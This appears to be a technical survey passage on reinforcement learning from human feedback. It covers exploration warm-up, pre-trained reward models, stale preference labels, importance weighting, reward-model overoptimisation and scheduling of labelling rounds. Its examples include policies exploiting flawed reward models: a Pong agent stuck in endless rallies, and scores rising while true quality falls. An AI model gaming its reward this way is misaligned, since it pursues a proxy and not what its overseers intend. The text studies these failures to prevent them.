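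Exploration also helped the older on-policy approach. Lee and colleagues rebuilt Christiano and colleagues' method with PPO and added the same exploration phase, which improved its performance on Quadruped-walk and on a similar task with a two-legged robot. They report no such gain on the third locomotion task, Cheetah-run. PEBBLE has more to gain from exploration because it is off-policy and can keep learning from the early experience.

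With the full method, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 labels, compared with about 900 in 2017. They did the labelling themselves and changed several parts of the method at once, so exploration may not account for the whole reduction.

Variety is useful only if it includes behaviour that matters for the task. The entropy reward depends on distance between situations, so an arm waving in empty space can earn as much as one opening a drawer. Hejna and Sadigh found that exploration brought no large improvement on robot-arm tasks and left it out of their experiments. They suspect that a walking robot can quickly explore enough of the situations it needs, whereas an arm has to reach a particular object and then handle it correctly, which rarely happens in a random search for new positions.

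The policy can also lose what it learned by exploring as soon as labelling begins. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that performance fell sharply at this point on the two-legged and four-legged walking tasks when 30% of the labels were wrong. PEBBLE keeps the policy after exploration but resets the value network, which estimates future reward. The new value network then learns from a reward model fitted to a few unreliable labels, and its errors undo the policy's progress.

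Cheng and colleagues made the fall in performance smaller and the recovery faster by also training the reward model during exploration. It learns to predict the exploration reward, rescaled between −1 and 1, so that the policy, value network and reward model are consistent with one another when the labelled phase starts. However, an error rate of 30% is severe, and a reward model that initially rewards novelty still needs labels to learn the task.

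### Cheap data from poor behaviour

Random behaviour is of little use for comparisons, but it provides examples of failure. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) uses it to train the reward model without asking a rater.

Their method, SDP, collects 50,000 steps of behaviour from a random policy and gives every step the lowest possible reward. The reward model trains on these automatic scores. The same steps go into the policy's store of experience, and the policy then acts and learns for a short time. The rater's first comparisons come only from this new behaviour, so nobody spends time judging the original failures. When the researchers removed either the reward-model training or the policy's short learning phase, performance got worse. (They ran this test with numerical ratings instead of comparisons.)

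Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing methods, including PEBBLE, and tested each on nine simulated robot tasks. SDP significantly improved either the speed of learning or the final result in 23 of the 36 combinations, and made no significant difference in the other 13. Counting success on either measure makes a chance finding more likely, but if SDP had no effect, we would still expect fewer than four significant differences in 36 combinations.

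They also tested SDP with 16 people, most of whom worked in AI. Twelve taught a cart to swing up a pole with 48 labels, and seven taught a pendulum to swing up with 40. In both tasks, SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE alone on at least one of the two measures. Each trial took 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers chose these tasks because they need few labels, so the study is weaker evidence about harder ones.

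The automatic scores are all set to the minimum, so they are wrong whenever a step deserves more. This does little harm if nearly all the data is bad, as random behaviour usually is on these tasks. Data from another task can also work. Muslimani and Taylor used data from a partly trained standing policy to help teach walking, and did about as well as with data from the walking task itself. The policies that supplied this data had reached only 15–20% of a fully trained policy's score on their own tasks. With better data, the minimum score would be a worse guess, and the method would start to penalise useful behaviour.

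### Reward models trained on earlier tasks

A reward model learns what to avoid from examples of poor behaviour, and it can also learn what to reward from labels on related tasks. For example, a model trained to score opening windows and drawers has already learned some of what it needs to score opening a door.

Hejna and Sadigh pre-train the reward model on such tasks with an algorithm called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning). Ordinary training on all the tasks together would look for one compromise, which works badly when one task rewards opening a drawer and another rewards closing it. MAML looks for starting weights from which a few updates are enough to fit any one of them. If ψ stands for the starting weights and D_i for the labels from task i, each training step is

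ψ ← ψ − b ∇ Σ L(ψ − a ∇L(ψ, D_i), D_i)

where L is the usual cross-entropy loss, ∇ is its gradient with respect to ψ, and a and b are step sizes. The inner expression adjusts the weights to task i. The outer one changes the starting point so that the loss after this adjustment is lower, summed over all tasks.

On a new task, the reward model starts from ψ and adapts to the first labels. Each time more labels arrive, it returns to ψ and adapts again to all the labels collected so far. When Hejna and Sadigh instead continued ordinary training from the pre-trained weights, the results were generally better than PEBBLE's but worse than the full method's.

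They tested it on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. After pre-training on ten tasks, the method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of six new ones. It used 200 to 2,500 simulated labels per task, a twentieth of the largest number that Lee and colleagues had used. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few labels.

The saving applies only to labels on the new task. Pre-training used 25 variations of each of the ten tasks, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in all. A program answered them using the known reward functions, and scripted expert policies produced much of the behaviour. This takes little work in a simulator whose designers have already written the rewards, but people answering 750 comparisons an hour would need 2,000 hours. The method therefore makes most sense when suitable data already exists from earlier projects, or when many new tasks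 can use the same pre-training.

Hejna and Sadigh also tested their method with a person who knew both the tasks and this kind of learning. For each task, the person trained two policies with it and two with PEBBLE, all four at the same time.

| Task | Questions per policy | Approximate time for all four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Move a point to a hidden goal | 36 | 22 minutes |
| Reach a hidden goal with a two-jointed arm | 48 | 28 minutes |
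| Close a window | 64 | 45 minutes |
| Close a door | 100 | 1 hour |

The times include waiting for the policies to train, and the question counts include questions the person skipped. Pre-training the reward model led to better results on the two goal-reaching tasks, and PEBBLE failed completely to close the window. With pre-training, the person also skipped fewer questions and made fewer mistakes on the window and door tasks. Near the end of the window task, for example, one question from the pre-trained model showed a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE's question at the same stage showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. Pre-training therefore made the questions easier to answer and reduced the number needed.

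Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, answered 48 questions per policy for the two-jointed arm. All four users got better results with pre-training, but performance began to decline when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

On the door task, PEBBLE made some progress by slamming the arm into the door, which is enough to close it, while the pre-trained reward model favoured grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh give this task as an example of earlier training constraining the new reward too much. They expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better on a task very different from the earlier ones.

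They also moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm. With pre-training, the arm ended closer to the target than with PEBBLE at all four goal positions. But its average reaching error was still about 6 centimetres, and the researchers had defined success as within 2.5 centimetres. For pushing a block, the average errors were about 6 and 19 centimetres, against a limit of 5.

### Supervised fine-tuning for language models

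With language models, the policy starts out fluent, and the reward model usually starts from a pre-trained language model too, so neither has to learn language from human labels. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an extra stage in which developers train the reward model on existing preference data before using any responses from the current policy.

A base model, trained only on a large body of general text, can still be a poor starting point. It may continue a question instead of answering it, or give an answer without the reasoning that the user wants. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of InstructGPT, trains the model to imitate written examples of good answers. Like the Atari demonstrations, these examples provide a better starting point but take human effort to produce.

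*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) examines how to divide a fixed amount of data between written answers and comparisons. Its more than 1,000 training runs cover summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics, with 100 to 20,000 examples per task and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The study mostly uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and penalises drift from the starting model.

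Comparisons are a poor use of the first few hundred examples. With fewer than 1,000 examples, the best choice was to collect only written answers. With larger budgets, it was better to make most of the examples comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written answers, worked about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them written answers.

Leaving out written answers worked badly, especially in mathematics. Spending less than 10% of the budget on them before training on comparisons improved results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, by 15–20%. To find out why, the researchers read 50 responses from each of several models. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when told to work step by step. Training it on 10,000 comparisons produced some reasoning but did not reliably teach it the required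 format. When written answers made up 10% of the same budget, the model followed the format.

They suggest that DPO's penalty discourages step-by-step answers because these are so unlike the base model's usual replies. Training on a few written answers first moves the starting point, so the policy has less far to move from it. In line with this, weakening the penalty slightly improved mathematics performance even without written answers. On instruction following, where the base model's style was closer to the target, written answers improved performance more gradually.

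This cold start differs from the robots' warm-up because Raghavendra and colleagues used comparisons collected in advance, so a weak policy did not make the pairs less informative. If raters had compared the base model's own one-word replies, the comparisons would also have been less informative. The experiments changed the number of written answers but not their quality, so they give no estimate of how many comparisons better answers would save.

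The best way to divide the budget also depends on prices. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written answer and $0.67 for a human comparison. When a language model produced the data for their mathematics task, an answer cost about $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. They recalculated the results for answers priced from one-fifth to ten times as much as comparisons. At most of these prices, it was best to buy a small set of written answers first and spend more of the remaining budget on comparisons.

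## Why do earlier labels go stale as the policy changes?

Early labels become less useful as the policy changes, even if they are correct. Suppose raters compare clips of a robot learning to walk, and most of their answers show that standing is better than falling. Those answers are still right a million steps later, but by then the robot seldom falls and moves with new gaits that nobody has compared. The reward model still scores these gaits, because a neural network returns a number for any input, but it has to extrapolate from clips of standing and falling.

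A stale label is a correct judgement about behaviour that the current policy seldom produces. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mismatch between preference data collected in advance and a language model's changing policy.

Reinforcement learning makes the mismatch worse because it favours behaviour that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 new gaits are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the model overrates the top-scoring gait by about 2.5 points, and the policy learns that gait. The policy also drops good gaits that the model underrates, so raters may never see them and correct the model's mistake.

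### Raters who change their answers

Labels can also become unreliable because the rater's preferences change. A rater who liked a fast, lurching gait on Monday may decide on Friday that it looks dangerous. Monday's label then no longer reflects what the rater wants, and the remedy is to ask again or discard it. This differs from staleness, because a stale label still matches the rater's preference and asking the same question again would produce the same answer.

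A rater's answers may also depend on how good the policy is. A rater scoring out of ten might give a robot's stumbling step an 8 early in training, but give the same step a 3 a week later, once the robot can walk. Comparisons reduce this problem because the rater sees both clips together, but they don't remove it. For example, a rater might compare early summaries on grammar and later ones on accuracy.

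Labels go stale even if the rater never changes, so a simulated rater that always answers from the same reward function is useful for studying staleness separately from changes in the rater.

### Old scores in the replay buffer

Off-policy algorithms have a related problem with stored rewards. They keep past experience in a replay buffer, where each step carries the score the reward model gave it at the time, and the value network learns from these scores.

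Suppose an early reward model gave a lunge a score of 0.9, and later labels lowered that score to 0.1. If half of the lunges in the buffer have the old score and half have the new one, the value network learns an average of 0.5. The policy is then partly following a reward model that the system has replaced.

Lee and colleagues solved this in PEBBLE by relabelling the buffer. After each labelling session, they trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, then used it to replace the score of every stored step. The policy and value network continued training on the relabelled buffer, and new steps entered it with scores from the current reward model.

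Relabelling needs computing time but no human work, so the large improvement it brought on the Quadruped-walk task came from making better use of the same labels.

Relabelling stored experience with an updated reward model does not help with stale human labels. If no label covers a particular gait, its new score is still an extrapolation. On-policy algorithms have no stored scores to correct, but their reward models still depend on old labels.

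### Labels collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. They used 700 simulated labels for each robotics task and averaged the results over five runs. For each Atari game, they used 5,500 labels and averaged over three runs. The results were poor, and the rater's mistakes or changes of mind could not explain this, because the simulated rater answered from the true reward.

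In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the distribution of states the policy visited kept changing.

A simple model with two features reproduces this failure. Let s be the number of points that the policy scores in a clip and m the number it loses. The true reward is s − m, and the reward model has to learn the weights a and b in

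R = a s + b m

Both weights start at zero. Suppose the early policy often misses the ball and never scores. Every clip then has s = 0, and the difference between the scores of clips A and B is

R(A) − R(B) = a(0 − 0) + b(m_A − m_B) = b(m_A − m_B)

The weight a does not appear in this difference, which is all the Bradley–Terry model uses, so no label can change a. Suppose the labels bring b to −1, its correct value. The reward model now ranks every pair of early clips correctly, but a is still zero and would stay zero after five million labels of the same kind.

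The policy then looks for the style of play with the highest learned reward:

| Style of play | Points scored per minute | Points lost per minute | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Endless rally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The endless rally gets the highest learned reward. Attacking play gets less because an attacking player sometimes loses a point and gets no credit for the points it wins.

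One comparison between a clip with a scored point and a clip without one would begin to correct a. But once the policy has settled into endless rallies, it no longer produces clips with scored points, so even new labels on its current play would not help. Raters have to see these clips while the policy still scores occasionally. In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues spread the labels over the whole of training, and with 3,300 simulated labels the policy performed nearly as well in Pong as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

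The real case is less clear-cut, because a random Pong player does score now and then and a neural network has no separate weight for scoring. Label coverage still matters when people supply the labels. In most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that the contractors worked at an uneven pace, which could have concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour.

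### Why more old labels may not help

In the Pong example, the early clips contained no information about scoring. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a problem remains even when the old data includes some of everything.

Their argument compares two reward models. Let π₁ be the policy that wrote the labelled responses and π_i the current one. The parameters θ° give the lowest expected loss on pairs from π₁, and θ* gives the lowest expected loss on pairs from π_i. If L_i is the loss on pairs from the current policy, then by definition

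L_i(θ°) ≥ L_i(θ*)

The two sides are normally equal only at the first training step, when the policies are the same. As labels accumulate, ordinary training brings the reward model closer to θ°, but the current policy needs θ*. The estimate is therefore inconsistent, meaning it does not converge to θ* even with unlimited data.

Earlier labels go stale because the reward model is too simple to reproduce the raters' judgement exactly. Suppose raters like summaries best at 30 words, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If the old policy writes 10 to 20 words, the best fit rewards length. Once the policy writes 30 to 40 words, the best fit penalises length. If nearly all the labels compare short summaries, the fitted model will keep rewarding length, however many labels there are. A reward model that could represent the peak at 30 words could fit both short and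 long summaries, given enough labels of each.

### Correcting with importance weights

One remedy is to ask raters about the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old labels and give more weight to those that concern responses the current policy is likely to write. The importance weight of a pair of responses A and B to the same prompt is

w(A, B) = [π_i(A) / π₁(A)] × [π_i(B) / π₁(B)]

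where π(A) is the probability that a policy writes A. If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of 6. The reward model then trains on the usual loss, with each pair's contribution multiplied by its weight. A language model can compute the probability of any response, so the correction requires no new labels or responses.

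The full formula also contains the probability that the rater prefers A to B, but this cancels out if the rater's preferences stay the same. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew et al., 2025) proposes a version for DPO that also allows for changes in prompts and preferences.

Reweighting can only use pairs already in the data, so it would not fix the Pong example, where no early clip shows a scored point. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible response some probability, so in theory the old policy could have written anything the current one writes. But a finite set of labels may contain no example of the new behaviour.

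### The price of reweighting

Uneven weights reduce the amount of information in a set of labels. Suppose there are 100 labels. Ninety concern pairs that the current policy seldom produces and have a weight of 0.1, while ten concern pairs that it produces often and have a weight of 9.1. The weights add up to 100, but the ten heavy labels make up 91% of the total. A standard measure, the effective sample size, gives the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as precise:

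(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / (90 × 0.1² + 10 × 9.1²) = 10,000 / 829 ≈ 12

The 100 old labels are therefore worth about 12 new ones.

Ackermann and colleagues also prove a guarantee that gets weaker as the weights grow. With n labels, a largest weight of W, and a loss of at most C on any pair, the corrected reward model satisfies

L_i(θ̃) − L_i(θ*) ≤ 4W ℜ_n + WC √((2/n) ln(2/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here θ̃ stands for the parameters fitted to the weighted labels, and ℜ_n measures how easily this type of reward model can fit random noise in n labels. Both terms shrink to zero as n grows, so the correction removes the inconsistency. But the second term stays the same size only if n grows as W². With a largest weight of 9.1, the guarantee needs about 83 times as many labels as it would with equal weights. This is a worst-case figure, and the loss in the example above is closer to a factor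 of 8.

Weights for text can be far larger. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the current policy makes each token of a 106-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 176 times more likely. A pair of such responses gets a weight of about 31,000, so a few labels could outweigh all the others.

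Ackermann and colleagues therefore make the weights nearly equal in their language-model experiments. They cap each pair's probability ratio at 10, then raise it to the power 0.001. No weight can then exceed 1.003, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of about 0.99. Only pairs that the current policy almost never generates lose much weight. Nearly equal weights make training more stable but bring back some of the original bias.

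### Experiments with corrected reward models

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the method on a small problem in which each action is a point in a square and the true reward has many peaks. The reward model had only four hidden units, so it could not fit the whole surface. Its accuracy on the current policy's actions soon fell, and with ordinary PPO the true reward rose and then declined. When the researchers instead retrained the reward model on the same labels after every 200,000 samples, using full, unflattened weights, the policy came close to the best possible result in three rounds.

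For language models, they trained reward models on about 278,000 pairs of responses, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples. The results show how often the larger model preferred a policy's response to a reference response:

| Task and policy | Standard method | Corrected, two rounds | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
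| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The standard method was PPO, except for the largest model, which used a similar algorithm called GRPO. The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows is from a single run. The gains were large for summaries and small for the chatbot. The method also beat PPO with as few as 25,000 labels, although DPO did better than both when labels were scarce. Retraining over three rounds increased the running time by 19%, from 549 minutes for PPO to 653.

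How much the weights contributed to the gain is less clear. Each time the researchers retrained the reward model, they also changed the penalty on policy drift to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate run on summaries, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the original reward model. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Reweighting therefore seems to explain a minority of the improvement, and the remaining gap is not much larger than the variation between runs. Varying the power used to flatten the weights between 0.001 and 0.03 produced win rates from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no clear trend.

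### Reward models that stop telling responses apart

A reward model trained on old labels may also give nearly the same score to all the new responses. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and measured the gap between their scores. The gaps shrank as PPO training continued, and by the end the reward model gave both responses similar scores for most prompts.

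They interpret this as the reward model losing its ability to distinguish subtle differences, but part of the change may reflect a real narrowing in the quality of the answers. A policy that has learned to write consistently good answers will produce pairs that are closer in quality, and an accurate reward model should give them closer scores.

Their method, MetaRM, tries to restore the gaps without new labels. For each prompt, the current policy writes five responses. Training then repeats these steps:

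1. Measure how far apart the reward model scores the new responses.
2. Make a temporary copy of the reward model, adjusted to push those scores further apart.
3. Calculate the usual loss of this copy on a batch of the original labelled pairs.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original reward model.

The second step spreads out the scores of the new responses, but these responses have no labels, so the information about which is better has to come from the old labels. According to Dou and colleagues, the update gives more influence to labelled pairs when learning from them also spreads out the new responses' scores.

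They tested MetaRM on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and reused the same human labels in every round. Human judges compared its responses to 100 prompts with those of the model before reinforcement learning:

| Round | Harmlessness (wins / losses) | Helpfulness (wins / losses) | Summaries (wins / losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% / 20% | 44% / 17% | 54% / 30% |
| 2 | 63% / 9% | 65% / 8% | 57% / 31% |
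| 3 | 72% / 6% | 69% / 2% | 63% / 22% |
| 4 | 68% / 5% | 65% / 12% | 77% / 16% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% / 19% |

The policy improved for three rounds on the two dialogue tasks and for four on summaries, and then its win rate fell. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so any one of these falls could be due to chance. But the win rate fell on all three tasks, and the pattern was the same when GPT-4 judged the responses.

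*MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that the best round beat ordinary PPO on all three tasks. Human judges preferred its responses in 58%, 67% and 54% of comparisons and PPO's in 18%, 5% and 27%. The researchers picked the best of several rounds, so extra training and selection may explain part of that advantage. In the fourth dialogue round, the reward kept rising while the quality of the responses fell, so the researchers still needed human judges or GPT-4 to decide when to stop.

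### Over-optimisation and the number of labels

Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising but the true quality stops improving or falls. In the standard early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then tracked both the learned score and the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

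For reinforcement learning, the gold score R followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The gold score rises to a peak and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) explains that α and β depend on the number of labels and the size of the reward model. The slope of the curve is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score peaks at βd.

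A small change in β can move the peak a long way. As an illustration, suppose α is 1 and extra labels reduce β from 0.30 to 0.25. The peak moves from d = 10.3 (a KL divergence of about 106) to d = 20.1 (about 403), and the best gold score rises from 3.1 to 5.0. Gao and colleagues fitted curves for reward models of different sizes, keeping the number of labels at 90,000, and found that α could stay the same for every size while β changed smoothly.

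Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. The 2024 study found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

The formula by Aouad and colleagues also implies that once the allowed KL divergence exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, moving the policy further brings no benefit without more labels. A law of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in their experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

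Under the most favourable assumption, that every labelled response is relevant to every prompt, 90,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 12. Doubling that divergence would take about 16 billion comparisons. The formula ignores similarities between responses, so these numbers are not practical limits, but they illustrate how little a larger batch of labels may add if all the labels are collected before training.

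### How much value do old labels keep?

The language-model experiments suggest that ordinary training leaves some of the useful information in old labels unused. In a single longer run by Ackermann and colleagues, five rounds with the same labels raised the win rate on summaries from 59.7% to 74.9%, with most of the gain in the first few rounds. The result from changing only the drift penalty also supports this, because even the original reward model was still useful after the policy had moved beyond the usual limit.

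Real labels on old responses also did better than invented labels on new ones. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that samples ten responses from the current policy, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as preferred. With the 1-billion-parameter model, its win rate on summaries averaged 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO and 73.6% for their own method, though the results with invented labels varied widely between runs.

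The 2017 experiment that collected labels only at the start of training is the strongest evidence that early labels go stale. Its results probably differ from those with language models because of the starting policy. A random robot or Pong player does almost nothing that a trained one does, so its clips cover little of the later behaviour. A fine-tuned language model can already write summaries, so its first labels concern many of the qualities that matter at the end. The language-model experiments also reached a limit after three to five rounds.

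Stale labels are easy to miss because a reward model can stay accurate on old test pairs while it gets worse on new responses. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, MetaRM and ordinary training were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the original data, but they scored the current policy's responses very differently. A useful accuracy test therefore needs some labels on those responses. None of these experiments compared reusing old labels with buying new human labels, so they did not measure how many old labels are worth one new one.

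Old labels can also protect what the policy has already learned. If the Pong player stops missing the ball and the reward model then trains only on recent clips, m is zero in every clip and no label supports the penalty for losing a point. Regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero, would gradually remove that penalty, and the policy could start missing again. Lee and colleagues avoided this by training the reward model on all labels, old and new. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues instead trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels had enough weight.

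## When and how often should new labels be collected?

Researchers with a fixed number of labels have to decide when to collect them. Early labels provide the reward model's initial training data but become less relevant as the agent's behaviour changes. Later labels cover more relevant behaviour but may come too late, as they would for a Pong agent that has already settled into endless rallies.

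### A labelling rate that falls over time

Christiano and colleagues asked for labels quickly at first and then more and more slowly, which they called "label annealing". For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons (175 out of 700) showed the behaviour of an untrained policy. After T frames of training, the labelling rate was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

The labelling rate fell to half its initial value after 2 million frames and to a third after 4 million. For Atari, after the initial 500 comparisons, the rate dropped in steps every 5 million frames, to roughly half after 5 million and a third after 10 million.

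Adding up the rate over time gives the total number of labels. If c is the starting rate and k is the constant (2 or 5 million), then

labels by time T = ∫₀ᵀ c k / (t + k) dt = c k ln(1 + T/k)

This total grows by c k ln 2 each time T + k doubles. Once T is much larger than k, doubling the training time nearly doubles T + k, so each doubling of training time adds about the same number of labels.

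The table applies the smooth version of the formula to the 5,000 Atari labels that remained after the first 500. It treats a frame as one of the run's 50 million timesteps, and compares the result with a constant rate:

| Stretch of training (million steps) | Labels at the falling rate | Labels at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1,445 | 500 |
| 5–15 | 1,445 | 1,000 |
| 15–35 | 1,445 | 2,000 |
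| 35–50 | 664 | 1,500 |

This schedule suits a policy that changes fast at first and then settles down, but it works less well when the policy makes a major advance late in training. If the policy first reaches a new level of a game after 45 million steps, only about 200 labels remain for everything it does there.

The schedule also affects how long old labels stay in use, because the Atari reward model kept only the latest 3,000. With the falling rate, the oldest label still in use at the end of the run dates from about step 8 million, compared with step 20 million if the rate had been constant.

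Christiano and colleagues did not compare this schedule with a constant labelling rate, so their results support spreading labels over training but not this particular schedule. With human raters, they could follow it only approximately. Progress on Hopper, the one-legged robot, was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

### Fixed sessions

A simpler plan, which PEBBLE uses, is to hold a labelling session every K steps and ask for M comparisons in each. A run of T steps then uses M × T/K labels. For example, a run of 50 million steps could collect 5,000 labels through 500 comparisons every 5 million steps or 50 comparisons every 500,000 steps.

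Short gaps between labelling sessions keep the reward model up to date but are inconvenient for the rater. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and an Atari run took about a day. With 50 comparisons per session, a rater would work for about three or four minutes roughly every 15 minutes, day and night. With 500, the rater would work for 25 to 40 minutes every two and a half hours, but between sessions the policy would train for 5 million steps on a reward model with no labels for its newest behaviour.

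A project can also combine the two plans by keeping K fixed and reducing M over time.

### Rounds of labelling for language models

Language-model developers usually collect labels in much larger sessions, or rounds. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that updating a language model takes a lot of computation, so it makes sense to update it rarely and collect a large batch of labels each time. In the version the paper studies, each round begins by updating two policies on all the labels so far. Both policies then answer the same randomly chosen prompts, and raters compare the two answers to each prompt.

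In the more common version, which *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses, both answers come from the same model.

Anthropic updated the preference models and policies for an early assistant about once a week with fresh human feedback, and found that this efficiently improved both the data and the models (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Meta collected the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, according to Lambert, which would take more than three months at one stage a week.

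Developers have disclosed less about recent models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent public sets of human preferences he knows of are from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. He adds that nobody outside the companies knows what share of the latest models' preference labels comes from humans rather than AI. The early Anthropic and Meta projects therefore remain the main public examples of labelling in rounds, and they may not reflect current practice.

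### Why rounds take weeks

Lambert also describes how developers buy labels from outside companies. The two sides first agree on detailed instructions, including how to handle unusual cases. The labels then arrive in weekly batches. A typical contract lasts six weeks, and a smaller contract costs about $500,000.

The first weeks are mostly for calibration, as the buyer checks the labels and the two sides narrow down what they want. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of these early batches for poor quality. They hope the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week, which leaves only one or two batches to collect from the improved model.

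Buyers can't easily change the timing either. Labelling companies plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, and buyers must book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks in advance. A team that realises it should wait for its next model may have to collect the labels anyway. If its training code isn't ready, the labels become outdated before anyone uses them. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the last weeks of a contract still collecting comparisons from models they don't trust.

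Collecting written example answers is easier to schedule. Developers train the base model directly on these answers, so they don't have to come from its latest version.

### Fresh responses without fresh labels

A policy can keep generating new responses even when new human labels are weeks away. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps by comparing two ways of using one fixed set of human labels. The offline method trained the policy directly on the labelled pairs. The online method first used the labels to train a preference model, which predicts which of two responses a rater would choose. The policy then generated new pairs throughout training and the preference model labelled them, so the online method used new responses but no new human labels.

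Both methods used the same loss. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model replaced human raters. The experiments used four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally gave a higher win rate. Its best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, with the largest gains on summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and kept the online settings fixed, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the offline method's lower win rates. But they did not give the two methods equal computing power, and online training needs more.

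Both methods learn from the same labels, so it isn't obvious why one should do better. Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations.

Online training covers more kinds of response than offline training. To test whether this explained its better results, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs for offline training. In their original order, the pairs reproduced the online result, as expected. In random order, they were little better than the ordinary offline data, except on the chat dataset. Variety alone therefore could not explain most of the gap between online and offline training. It also mattered that each pair arrived while the policy was likely to write such responses. A little shuffling did no harm, so the pairs do not need to match the current policy exactly.

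**Quality of responses.** Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training does worse because its data contains poor answers. When they used pairs written by the fully trained online policy, offline training still improved only slightly on its starting point. This contradicts a standard theoretical result, which predicts that the offline policy will improve on the policy that wrote its data. They suspect the theory fails because it assumes the data covers every possible response.

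A policy trained on comparisons can also judge a pair of responses, by picking the one that its training has made relatively more likely. The separate preference models were better judges than the offline policies. However, a policy's accuracy as a judge was a poor guide to how well it wrote. Offline policies judged 60–70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies did no better than chance but wrote better responses. Offline training had made both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely, and the rejected ones even more so, which let the policy rank pairs correctly without teaching it to write the preferred response.

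The researchers also tried a simpler loss, which trains the policy to imitate the preferred response in each pair. Online training still did better than offline training on most datasets, but on the chat dataset offline training did about as well or slightly better. Shuffled online data also worked about as well as online training, so variety may explain more of the gap with this loss.

**Size of the policy.** Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but only slowly.

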